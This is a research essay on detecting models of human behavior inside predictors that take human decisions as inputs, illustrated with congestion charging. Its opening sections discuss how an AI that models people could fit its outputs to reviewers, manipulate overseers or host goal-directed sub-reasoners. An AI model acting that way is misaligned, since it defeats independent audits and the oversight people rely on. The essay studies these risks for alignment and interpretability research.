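# Detecting models of human behavior inside predictors that take human decisions as inputs

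## Predictors that take human decisions as inputs

A scenario-conditioned predictor is a learned network that receives some human decisions as inputs and predicts what follows from them. A decision might be a tax, a vaccination schedule or the route a car is about to take. These decisions are called scenario inputs because the user supplies them and the network does not predict them. Some proposals for safer artificial intelligence rely on this arrangement because a network that is given people's decisions seems to have no need to learn how people decide.

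No user fixes every decision that matters. A city can fix a toll, but thousands of drivers then choose whether to pay it. These unfixed human decisions affect the outcome but are not among the scenario inputs. Training favors whatever makes the forecasts accurate, so the network may learn information about how people make these choices even though nobody intended it to. Its list of inputs does not show whether this has happened.

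### Three examples

Among predictors that take human decisions as inputs, climate emulators come closest to having no model of human behavior. An emulator is a fast learned substitute for a physical climate simulation. The one in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) takes a path of emissions over time and returns a path of temperatures. The standard emissions paths are based on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of scenarios for the world's economy and population, which *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) links to both greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions. Human behavior therefore shapes the inputs, but the emulator mainly has to learn physics, because its training temperatures come from a simulator with no people in it. It could still learn a little about people. If the user supplied only carbon dioxide emissions,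 a network could learn which aerosol levels usually go with them, and that association comes from how people run economies.

Driving is nearly the reverse. A self-driving car compares several candidate paths and needs a forecast of how nearby road users would respond to each, a task that *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) names in its title. The method in *INTERACT* (2026) uses a network called SMART, which cuts each vehicle's movement into short segments, represents every segment as a token (a discrete symbol), and predicts the next token of every vehicle from all the earlier ones:

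$$p(a_{1:T}^{1:N} \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid a_{<t}^{1:N}, C)$$

Here $a_t^n$ is the token of vehicle $n$ at step $t$, and $C$ is the map and the movements observed so far. To test a plan, the software replaces the car's own tokens with the planned ones and reads out only the other vehicles' tokens. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) likewise feeds sampled paths of the car into a generative model of the surrounding traffic. We would expect such networks to contain some information about people, since they largely predict what people do.

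A city air-quality model given a congestion charge lies between these cases. Suppose a network receives the weather, the road map and the size of the charge, and predicts the concentration of fine particles at each monitoring station. The charge is fixed, but drivers still choose whether to travel, detour around the zone or stay home, and their choices determine how much exhaust enters the air and where. Because neither the inputs nor the outputs describe drivers' behavior, the network could model it in its intermediate calculations without anyone noticing.

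New York's congestion charge began on January 5, 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. Drivers pay $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at certain times. Researchers at Cornell University found 22 percent less particle pollution inside the zone and about 10 percent less on Long Island, and their lead author told Newsday that Long Island's air improved as drivers changed routes or took public transportation. In August 2026, the city's health department found that air in the zone had stayed the same or improved marginally, according to 6sqft's *Congestion pricing has had little impact on NYC air quality* (2026). The department compared its readings with a projection of air quality without the charge, which is the sort of figure a scenario-conditioned predictor would supply. In *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling*, the department estimates that traffic accounts for only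 about 14 percent of the city's fine-particle emissions, so any effect of drivers' decisions has to be detected amid much larger emissions from other sources.

A network's prediction "given a charge" can also be either conditional or interventional. In a conditional prediction, the charge is an observation, and so evidence about the city that chose it, which may already have had good trains and few car commuters. An interventional prediction forecasts what follows if someone sets the charge from outside, whatever the people involved would have chosen. A council deciding on a toll usually needs the interventional kind.

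### Why keep models of people out

The case for doing so goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were thinking mainly of systems that learn what people value or approve of. Predictors need a broader definition, so here a human model is any internal structure that carries and uses information about how people behave, from a stored statistical pattern to a representation of people as choosing according to their goals and beliefs.

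Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason is that an AI's model of people can make audits of its work less independent. For example, a very capable AI might design a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders first test it on invented city data, and the designs look good and come with sensible arguments and metrics. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, the designs probably are good. If it also models what people approve of, the designs may look good because it has fitted them to the reviewers, whose judgment is the only test available. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more information the outputs share with the judgment used to audit them, the less independent the audit is.

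This applies better to a system that searches for acceptable designs than to a predictor, which is scored during training against what actually happened. It still partly applies to predictors, because developers who discard networks whose forecasts look wrong to them will select for forecasts that look right over many rounds. Kumar and Garrabrant consider such "outer-loop" pressure real but weaker.

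They also worry about manipulation. A good psychological model of people makes it much easier to find the mistakes an overseer will make, or to predict how the overseer will respond to a given move, and they regard a system that models people accurately as close in design to one that manipulates them. Their other concern is bugs. If a programming error, such as the flipped sign in their toy example, gives a system the wrong objective, they would rather that objective concerned puzzles than human preferences. OpenAI later had almost exactly that accident while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2. A code change reversed the sign of a reward based on human ratings, and the model learned to write only the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to rate lowest. Without information about what people disliked, the same error would not have pushed the model so directly toward it.

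Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models may be hard even for someone who tries. Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they observe that tasks which seem independent of people still contain information about them. A transit system serves human passengers, so even specifying the problem of designing one provides information about people. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. The congestion charge example has the same problem more plainly, because the air quality in the training data depends partly on what drivers chose.

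Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that avoiding human models sacrifices too much usefulness. Shah argued that each bit of information about the desired behavior halves the space of things a system might do, and that selecting the behavior people want takes many bits. A system with that information understands people well, perhaps only implicitly. Without it, a system will be less useful and will hit a ceiling in many domains. So Shah thought avoiding human models makes strategic sense only in futures where developers can do without the most useful systems.

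By February 2021, when Garrabrant and Shah debated the matter in a recorded conversation, the main issue had become oversight. Shah objected that people who supervise how a system reasons will teach it about people in the process, and that giving up this supervision could reduce safety more than keeping the system ignorant of humans would improve it. Garrabrant's reasons had also changed. He now argued that it should be easier to tell a system that thinks about physics from one that thinks about people than to tell harmless thinking about people from the manipulative kind. That makes a ban on all human models attractive, but only if someone can look inside a network and tell whether it contains one. Neither of them had a method for this, though Garrabrant suggested mutual information with humans as a rough idea of what to look for. Donald Hobson, a participant, objected that this criterion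 is too easy to meet, and that the test should measure information about humans beyond what physics and other background facts already imply. His correction matters for the air-quality model because almost any number in it, including the temperature, correlates with human activity somehow. A test that counted every such correlation would conclude that every network contains a human model.

### Present-day positions

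The wish to leave people out of the model partly carries over to guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches proposed in 2024. These approaches aim to derive quantitative safety guarantees from a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. One explanation of the approach says that the world model may have to cover human behavior, but that it would probably be better to avoid this. This is only a parenthetical remark, so it shows a preference rather than a worked-out plan.

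Practical work has not yet faced this test. Safeguarded AI, a program of the British funding agency ARIA, works on AI-assisted verification of this sort, and Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, names cybersecurity as its initial focus. A proof about an operating-system kernel can cover every possible input, so it needs no forecast of what users or attackers will choose. The domains listed for possible later work include transport routing, epidemiology, climate and macroeconomic modeling. Researchers could also try to cover every possible behavior of a population, but the resulting bounds would probably be too loose to guide policy. They would then have to build expectations about people into the world model, or train a network that may learn such expectations without their knowledge.

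LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing a system called Scientist AI, takes the opposite approach. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, want a predictive model of everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". They consider a predictor dangerous if it has goals, and accept knowledge of people in one that has none. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore expect an honest predictor to model other agents' planning and deception without choosing its own outputs to cause any particular outcome. Two features of training are meant to ensure this. The data record most human writing as claims that somebody made, not as facts or as behavior to imitate, and no training signal depends on what happens after the system releases a prediction.

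Fornasiere and colleagues apply the restriction when the system is used. In the public interface they envisage, users may ask factual questions but not how agents would behave, and another instance of the system filters the queries. Yet their examples of useful questions include whether a given policy would decrease carbon emissions, which no one can answer without some view of how people will respond to the policy. A question about a congestion charge likewise falls on the boundary between factual questions and questions about behavior. The filter is important because Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety guarantee cases where people put an honest predictor to harmful use.

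Outside safety research, researchers tend to favor richer models of humans. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends that robots' world models include theory of mind, the ability to attribute intentions to others, because people change their behavior in response to what a robot does.

### The question

A trained scenario-conditioned predictor might represent people for all, some, or none of the unfixed human decisions that affect its outcome. Representing them for only some decisions is a serious possibility. A network that predicts pollution readings at several stations would lose accuracy by ignoring a driver's detour, which moves exhaust from one neighborhood to another. But a driver who takes the subway and a driver who stays home each remove one car from the road, so distinguishing them would not evidently improve the predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist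 AI* states a general expectation that a predictor cannot do well by memorizing facts and must learn theories, including theories of how sociological groups interact. Whether a much narrower network does the same is an empirical question.

Researchers can look for signs of a model of human behavior in a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as the share of drivers who detour, from those numbers. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a study of networks that predict physical scenes, uses linear probes to check whether a quantity is easy to read off and non-linear probes to check whether it is present in a more complex form. Ablation, which means removing a component of the network or a direction in its activations to see how its predictions get worse, gives evidence about whether the network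 uses what a probe has found. With data restriction, developers train the network on data that contain no information about human behavior, either because someone removed it (Paul Christiano proposed hiding such information in 2021) or because it was never there.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a scenario-conditioned predictor contains a model of human behavior. The nearest work, *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), trained networks on 4,000 episodes in a simulated environment, POKEWORLD, and tested which hidden physical properties of objects could be read from them. The readout of stiffness did no better than chance when a network received touch as an input, but the score rose to 0.43 when a network had to predict touch without receiving it. If the same pattern held for people, a network given traffic counts as an input would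 contain little information about drivers' dispositions, and one trained to predict traffic would contain more. This is at best a hypothesis to test, because drivers' habits, unlike the stiffness of a simulated object, change with the price. The same experiments also suggest testing separately whether a network contains information and whether it can use it. With one of the training objectives, the network barely improved at predicting the effects of new actions even when the researchers gave it the true physical parameters.

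## What it would mean for a network to represent people

Before testing a network for a human model, researchers have to decide what counts as one. A network that forecasts cleaner air every Sunday contains information about people, and so does one that predicts how drivers would respond to an untried toll. These two networks call for different tests and raise different safety worries, so it helps to divide human models into three grades.

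### Three grades of human model

The weakest grade is an aggregate regularity, a stored statistical pattern of behavior. Suppose the air-quality network in the congestion charge example receives the date as well as the weather, the road map and the size of the charge. It will probably learn to predict fewer fine particles on Sundays. This dip is information about people, because no physical process makes air cleaner every seventh day, but fewer people drive to work on Sundays. The network could still predict the dip by subtracting a fixed number from its Sunday forecast, without anything inside it that corresponds to a commuter or even a car.

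A latent human state is a property of people that the network infers and that its inputs do not contain directly. Low pollution readings beside the main roads on a windless Tuesday morning suggest that many people are working from home, so the evening rush will probably be light too. If the network also receives these readings, computes something like the number of people at home, and lowers its evening forecast to match, it contains a latent human state. This estimate can change from one Tuesday to the next, unlike the Sunday dip, which is the same every week.

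The strongest grade is an agent model, which represents people as choosing based on their goals and beliefs, so that predicted choices change when incentives change. Here the network would represent the time and money drivers would gain or lose on each route and derive their choices from that. If the charge rose from $9 to $15, the network would predict that some drivers switch to the highway around the zone.

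However, a network could respond to the price without representing drivers as agents. If it were trained on several cities with different charges, it could store how far traffic fell at each price and interpolate between them, which would still be an aggregate regularity. To tell the two apart, a researcher could test incentives absent from the training data, for example by putting the same toll on the highway. An agent model would then predict that many drivers return to the zone, since avoiding it no longer saves money, while the stored curve would still predict that they take the highway.

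### When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues for a stricter definition taken from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about language models and linguistic properties such as grammatical number, but the criteria also apply easily to an estimate of how many people are working from home.

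A probe can establish the information criterion. Let $Z$ be the property and $h$ the activations. The information they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average prediction loss can never be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. For example, if researchers sort days into four equally common bands by the number of people at home, $H(Z)$ is 2 bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1.5 bits about the band.

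Showing that a network carries information about people is weak evidence that it represents them. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that if carrying information were enough, a heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Donald Hobson made much the same objection to mutual information as a test for human models. Information alone also cannot explain mistakes. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight to one wearing prisms that flip the image. The person wearing prisms reaches to the wrong side, even though both visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, under which a state cannot carry false information.

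To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that removes the information about the property from the activations and leaves everything else unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because the same activations may also carry information about, for example, the weather. If an edit damages that too, the forecast will get worse for that reason instead. Harding therefore proposes training probes for the other properties and requiring their readings to stay nearly the same. No experiment can check every other property, so researchers can only approximate this condition. The test is still necessary because networks can encode information that they never use.

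The third criterion covers errors. Suppose a parade closes the main roads one morning. Roadside readings fall, the network overestimates how many people are working from home, and its evening forecast comes out too low. Harding's test is to edit the activations until probes decode the true number. If the forecast improves, the wrong estimate at least partly caused the error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the possibility of error as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying the criteria to one task makes claims about representation less general, but this matters little for a predictor with one fixed task. The possibility of error still seems worth keeping as a criterion for practical reasons. If fixing the estimate of people at home corrects the forecast, and the other readings have not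 changed, it is hard to argue that the activations stood for something else.

The result also depends on how freely researchers may redescribe the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that each take four binary inputs. The first checks whether one pair of inputs matches, checks whether the other pair matches, and then compares the two results. In the second, one component computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and no component compares only the second pair. Yet a one-to-one relabeling of the second circuit's variables turns it into the first, including the missing comparison. With enough freedom to relabel, a researcher might find a variable for "drivers who detour" in a network that predicts pollution directly from the charge. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which readouts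 they will accept, such as linear probes on a particular layer.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask a different question, whether a language model has its own beliefs about what is true. They propose four standards, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Their earlier work found that accuracy alone establishes little. Probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true scored over 80 percent on common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent when the dataset included negated sentences. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. In the same way, a probe meant to detect people working from home could instead detect school holidays if the two coincided in its data.

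Coherence and uniformity would help to catch such mistakes. In the congestion charge example, coherence would require the estimated numbers of commuters who drive, take the train and stay home to add up to the total number of commuters. Uniformity would require the same probe to work in Queens and Manhattan, and in January and July. A failure of uniformity is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a network might track commuters in a piecemeal way that researchers cannot easily read. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic because a model might track truth that way.

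### Representing people as agents

An agent model needs a definition of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left, so it should go right. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left.

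The formal version gives every variable a second variable, its mechanism, which describes how the first depends on its causes. Call the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and its success in getting the cheese $U$, with mechanisms $\tilde D$, $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$. Moving the cheese changes $\tilde U$. The mouse's decision rule $\tilde D$ changes in response, and this makes $D$ a decision and $U$ its goal if two further conditions hold:

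- $\tilde D$ still responds to $\tilde U$ after the experimenter cuts off any effects of $U$ on other variables, so the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.
- $\tilde D$ stops responding once the experimenter cuts off the effects of $D$, because a choice with no consequences gives the mouse no reason to adapt.

The mouse's position fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

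Kenton and colleagues define what it is to be an agent, but a network can represent agents without being one. Under their definition, a policy that has finished training is generally not an agent because it no longer adapts, although the policy and its training process together can be. The same applies to a trained air-quality predictor. To represent drivers as agents, it would need internal counterparts of their choice of route, the consequences of each route and what drivers value, connected in the way the definition describes.

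Researchers could test for an agent model by editing the network's internal estimate of travel time on the highway, leaving the inputs alone, and seeing whether the predicted share of drivers on the highway changes. They could also edit the network so that both routes have the same consequences, in which case its predictions of route choice should stop responding to the price. Another test uses the fact that an agent adapts only to changes it can learn about. If a city began charging drivers without telling anyone, an agent model should predict almost no rerouting on the first morning, while a stored curve of traffic against price would predict an immediate drop in traffic.

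Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. Many commuters take the same route for years out of habit. They would fail the tests for agency, so an accurate model of them would fail the tests for an agent model. A negative result could therefore mean that the network models its subjects accurately.

### Three hard cases

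A table that correctly predicted how many commuters would take each road for every combination of date, weather and charge would still contain only aggregate regularities. Its predictions would not adapt to a change outside its columns, such as a new subway line. Adding a column for every possible change in incentives would make its predictions indistinguishable from those of an agent model, but the table would still contain no estimate of travel time for researchers to edit. Even thirty yes-or-no columns would require over a billion rows, while ten years of hourly readings provide about 88,000. A network that correctly predicts combinations it has not seen cannot simply have memorized them.

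The table still raises safety concerns, even though it is crude inside. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits depends on how much the outputs reveal about human judgment, regardless of what produced them. A table of commuters reveals little about what reviewers approve of, so this concern is slight here, but it would be greater for a table of reviewers' reactions. Manipulation is the more serious problem, because anyone with the complete table could search it for the price or announcement that produces the reaction they want, without needing a theory of psychology. The table does avoid what Kumar and Garrabrant call mind crime, the possibility that users mistreat a model of a person that is detailed enough to suffer. Looking up a row gives little reason to think that anything suffers, although whoever filled in the table may have needed such a model.

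A crowd modeled as a fluid is harder to classify. A simple traffic model treats cars on a road as a continuous substance:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl(\rho\, v(\rho)\bigr) = 0$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of cars per kilometer and $v(\rho)$ is their speed at that density. The equation assumes only that cars neither appear nor vanish along the road. All the information about people is in $v(\rho)$, an aggregate regularity that describes how much drivers slow down as the road fills.

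Suppose the model also divides the flow at each junction according to the time and tolls remaining on each route. A toll ten kilometers ahead then changes how traffic divides at the junction, whereas water at a fork does not respond to a blockage downstream until the water backs up. This version derives the crowd's route from its consequences, so it counts as an agent model even though it contains no individual drivers. That classification depends partly on the choice of variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a coarser or finer description may change whether their method finds an agent. A planner could use the model to steer traffic with prices. But the model contains nothing about the mistakes an individual overseer is likely to make, which Kumar and Garrabrant most want to keep out, and it gives no obvious reason to worry about mind crime.

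The third case is ROTE, a method introduced in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It predicts people's actions without an explicit description of what they believe or want. A language model writes short Python programs that might explain the moves a person has made so far, and ROTE gives more weight to the programs that fit those moves better. Each program has an internal state, such as "carrying a toy", that changes with events, and a rule for choosing the next action in that state.

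Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on people moving around a simulated grid. It predicted their next moves about as well as human observers did, and better than AutoToM, a method that infers beliefs and goals explicitly. Human observers did much better on some tasks, including the goal-directed task of moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The researchers had also asked participants to act out ten prepared scripts, such as patrolling the grid. This makes the result less general, because it favors ROTE, which looks for scripts.

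ROTE infers which program a person is following and what state that program is in, so it contains latent human states. Whether it also contains an agent model depends on the program. The rule "take the highway if the charge exceeds $12, and otherwise drive through the zone" responds to the price, but when the charge is above $12, it still picks the highway even if the highway gets the same toll. A program that searches for the cheapest route would send the driver back through the zone. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are simply dispositions to act, inferring the program amounts to inferring beliefs. Even so, the $12 rule leaves out the driver's goal, so it mispredicts how the driver responds to the highway toll.

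A fixed script is still useful to a manipulator, because it shows which cue triggers which action. Programs that search for ways to reach a goal raise a further concern. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that predicting goal-directed reasoners can turn into a search among candidates that are themselves goal-directed reasoners, some of which might pursue their own aims inside the system. They think modeling people increases this risk only slightly. The risk applies mainly to agent models, and a pattern such as a Sunday dip does not increase it.

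### Every decision, at least one, or none

The grades don't specify how many human decisions a network represents. The universal claim is that a scenario-conditioned predictor contains a human model for every unfixed human decision that affects its outcome. The partial claim is that it contains one for at least one such decision, and the null claim is that it contains none. Each claim also has to be made about a specific grade. For example, almost any accurate air-quality network that receives the date will predict a Sunday dip in pollution, which refutes the null claim for aggregate regularities but not for agent models.

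One decision missing from the network is enough to refute the universal claim, provided that decision matters to the outcome. The choice between taking the subway and staying home is therefore a poor candidate. Lighting a fireplace on a cold night is a better one because the smoke adds fine particles. If the network had no information about fireplace use beyond what the temperature implies, the universal claim would be false at every grade. To establish that the information is absent, researchers would have to show that their probe could have found it, for instance by using the same probe to find it in a control network known to contain it.

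The universal claim also becomes trivially false if the list of decisions is detailed enough. No city-wide model will represent which lane each driver chooses, though lane changes affect exhaust a little. The claim is worth testing only if researchers list the decisions beforehand and set a minimum effect that a decision must have on the forecast to count.

One well-supported example is enough to establish the partial claim and refute the null claim. Refuting the partial claim is much harder, because it means ruling out a model of human behavior for every decision on the list, in any form the network might use. A failed search rules out only the forms that the researchers looked for. The training data sometimes provide a separate argument. A climate emulator trained on a physical simulation with no people in it had little opportunity to acquire an agent model, whatever a probe finds. An air-quality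 network trained on measurements from a real city did have the opportunity, because those measurements reflected how drivers responded to a price.

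## Theory: when a predictor gains from modeling people

A network trained on measurements from a real city can learn about drivers. Whether training rewards this depends on how much the drivers' decisions affect the outcome and how much the network's inputs reveal about those decisions. We can calculate both in a small example.

### The sum over human decisions

Let $x$ be the scenario input, $h$ the network's other observations, $u$ an unfixed human decision and $y$ the outcome. The rules of probability give

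$$P(y \mid x, h) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, h, u)\, P(u \mid x, h)$$

The sum covers every choice people might make. For each choice $u$, $P(u \mid x, h)$ is the probability that people make it, and $P(y \mid x, h, u)$ is the distribution of outcomes that follows, which in the air-quality case is mostly physics. The best possible forecast therefore depends on how people behave, but the network only has to output the total, which it can store without storing these probabilities separately.

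Suppose a city decides at random each day whether to charge drivers, and a network predicts the probability that pollution will breach the legal limit, given only the charge and the type of day. In this invented example, traffic is heavy with probability 0.3 on a working day with the charge. Pollution breaches the limit with probability 0.6 in heavy traffic and 0.1 in light traffic, so the forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. On a holiday, traffic is heavy with probability 0.05, and the forecast falls to 0.125.

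A table with one entry for each type of day can store both forecasts as aggregate regularities, like the Sunday dip. Nobody could work out drivers' behavior from the 0.25 alone, because the forecast would be the same if traffic were heavy on half of all days and the breach probability on those days were 0.4.

### What knowing the decision would save

Developers often train such networks to reduce log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the network gave to what actually happened. The lowest average loss for a forecaster who sees $x$ and $h$ is the remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid X, H)$. A forecaster who also knew $u$ could get down to $H(Y \mid X, H, U)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information

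$$I(Y; U \mid X, H) = H(Y \mid X, H) - H(Y \mid X, H, U)$$

On the charged working day, this is 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 bits. On the holiday it is 0.05 bits, because traffic is almost always light and therefore easy to predict. For a commuter's choice between the subway and staying home, it is close to zero. Bits of log loss are therefore a convenient unit for the minimum effect a decision must have for the universal claim to cover it.

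A network can gain at most 0.19 bits, and its inputs may limit it to less. If its only inputs are the charge and the type of day, the best forecast is 0.25, and even a detailed simulation of every driver would give the same forecast from those inputs.

This changes when more observations bear on $u$. Suppose the network also receives readings from roadside sensors, each of which reads high with probability 0.8 in heavy traffic and 0.2 in light traffic, with independent errors. One sensor saves 0.06 bits, a third of the ceiling, and five save 0.15. By Bayes' rule, the odds of heavy traffic start at 3 to 7. Each high reading multiplies them by four, and each low reading divides them by four:

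| High readings out of five | Probability of heavy traffic | Breach forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.60 |

A network with one sensor could store a forecast for each reading, but with twenty sensors of differing reliability it would need about a million stored forecasts for working days alone. Adding up the evidence takes only twenty weights and a running total. That total estimates how many people are driving, which is a latent human state. The ceiling is 0.19 bits throughout, but the pressure to infer $u$ grows with the number of inputs that bear on it.

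When the probability of a breach depends only on traffic, the running total is just the forecast in different units. If $q$ is the probability of heavy traffic, the forecast is $0.1 + 0.5q$, so any network that outputs the forecast also contains $q$, however it computes it, and a probe that finds $q$ has found nothing beyond the forecast. But if wind also matters, and halves both breach probabilities, a forecast of 0.25 can mean $q = 0.3$ on a calm day or $q = 0.8$ on a windy one. A network that estimates traffic first and then adjusts for wind can reuse on windy days what it learned on calm ones. This makes an internal estimate of traffic useful, though a network with enough data could still learn each case separately.

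### Observing a charge and imposing one

So far the city has charged at random, but real officials have reasons for charging when they do. Suppose half of working days are busy and half are quiet, and the officials can tell which from a calendar of events that the network does not receive. They charge on 80 percent of busy days and 20 percent of quiet ones. Under the charge, traffic is heavy with probability 0.5 on busy days and 0.1 on quiet days, which makes the probability of a breach 0.35 and 0.15 respectively.

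Write $b$ for whether the day is busy or quiet. The conditional prediction is

$$P(y \mid x, h) = \sum_b P(y \mid x, h, b)\, P(b \mid x, h)$$

and the interventional prediction is

$$P(y \mid do(x), h) = \sum_b P(y \mid x, h, b)\, P(b \mid h)$$

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines $do(x)$ as replacing whatever normally determines $x$ with a fixed value. The second formula is valid here because only $b$ affects both the charge and the pollution. The two predictions differ only in the probability they assign to a busy day.

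If the officials chose to impose the charge, the probability of a busy day rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.31. If someone imposes the charge regardless of the calendar, the probability of a busy day stays at 0.5 and the forecast is 0.25, the same as under random charging. The extra six percentage points come from what the officials' choice indicates about their expectations, not from any effect of the charge.

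This counts against the idea that supplying a decision as an input keeps a network from modeling people. The network no longer has to predict the charge, but it gains from learning when officials tend to impose one. That gain disappears if developers add the officials' calendar to the inputs, because the charge then adds no information about the day.

Training on historical records favors the conditional prediction. Breaches occur on 31 percent of charged working days in those records, so a network that answered 0.25 would lose about 0.013 bits per charged day on average. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) describes the same bias in networks that predict how other drivers will respond to a robot car's planned path. In recorded traffic, drivers react to each other, so a car's path contains evidence about what the others were doing. To predict what happens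 when the robot follows a fixed plan, a model has to remove the causal arrows from the other cars to the robot's movements. The paper points out that a model that keeps those arrows will always score better on recorded data, even if it gives the robot a wrong prediction about whether another car will yield at a roundabout.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not solve this. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models of a disease that produce identical records for patients on either of two treatments. If another drug held every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level, the first treatment would work for 20 percent of patients and the second for 80 percent in one model. In the other model, the figures would be 80 and 40 percent. Someone with only the records could not tell which model was right, and a network trained on them could contain either.

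### Belief states

The running total of evidence about traffic is a simple belief state, which is a probability distribution over a process's hidden states given everything observed so far. Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of optimal prediction, describes which differences between histories a predictor has to keep track of. It groups two histories together if they lead to the same distribution over futures. These groups, called causal states, are the most compact summary of the past that loses no predictive power.

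*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the theory to processes that receive inputs, which formally correspond to scenario-conditioned predictors. In the congestion charge example, two histories belong to the same group if they give the same pollution forecasts under every future sequence of charges. This grouping separates days with many drivers from days with few, but merges days that differ only in how many non-drivers took the subway.

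Some hidden states cannot be determined from any fixed number of recent observations. In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, a sequence of zeros and ones, the ones always come in blocks of even length. A zero can come next only if the current block has an even number of ones so far. Because the block can be arbitrarily long, an optimal predictor has to keep track of whether that number is odd or even.

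Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks form belief states. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and trained them on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are small random machines that move among hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities over the hidden states, then after symbol $s$ it becomes

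$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(s)}}{\eta\, T^{(s)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(s)}$ contains the joint probability of each move and the emission of $s$, and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. For a three-state process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations recovered it. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the recovered pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of the regression.

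Their other process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network still represented them separately. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, so discarding it would make that later prediction worse. Such distinctions may similarly help an air-quality network that forecasts every hour, but they are less likely to help one that makes a single forecast for tomorrow.

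These transformers are passive predictors, so the results apply fairly directly to scenario-conditioned predictors. But the results are experimental, and the theory behind them is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a summary forward from step to step, and to predict as well as possible it must keep all the relevant information in that summary. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

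*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. The full history itself meets this definition. A transformer has access to all its earlier inputs, so it can predict well without compressing them into anything a researcher would recognize as an estimate of traffic.

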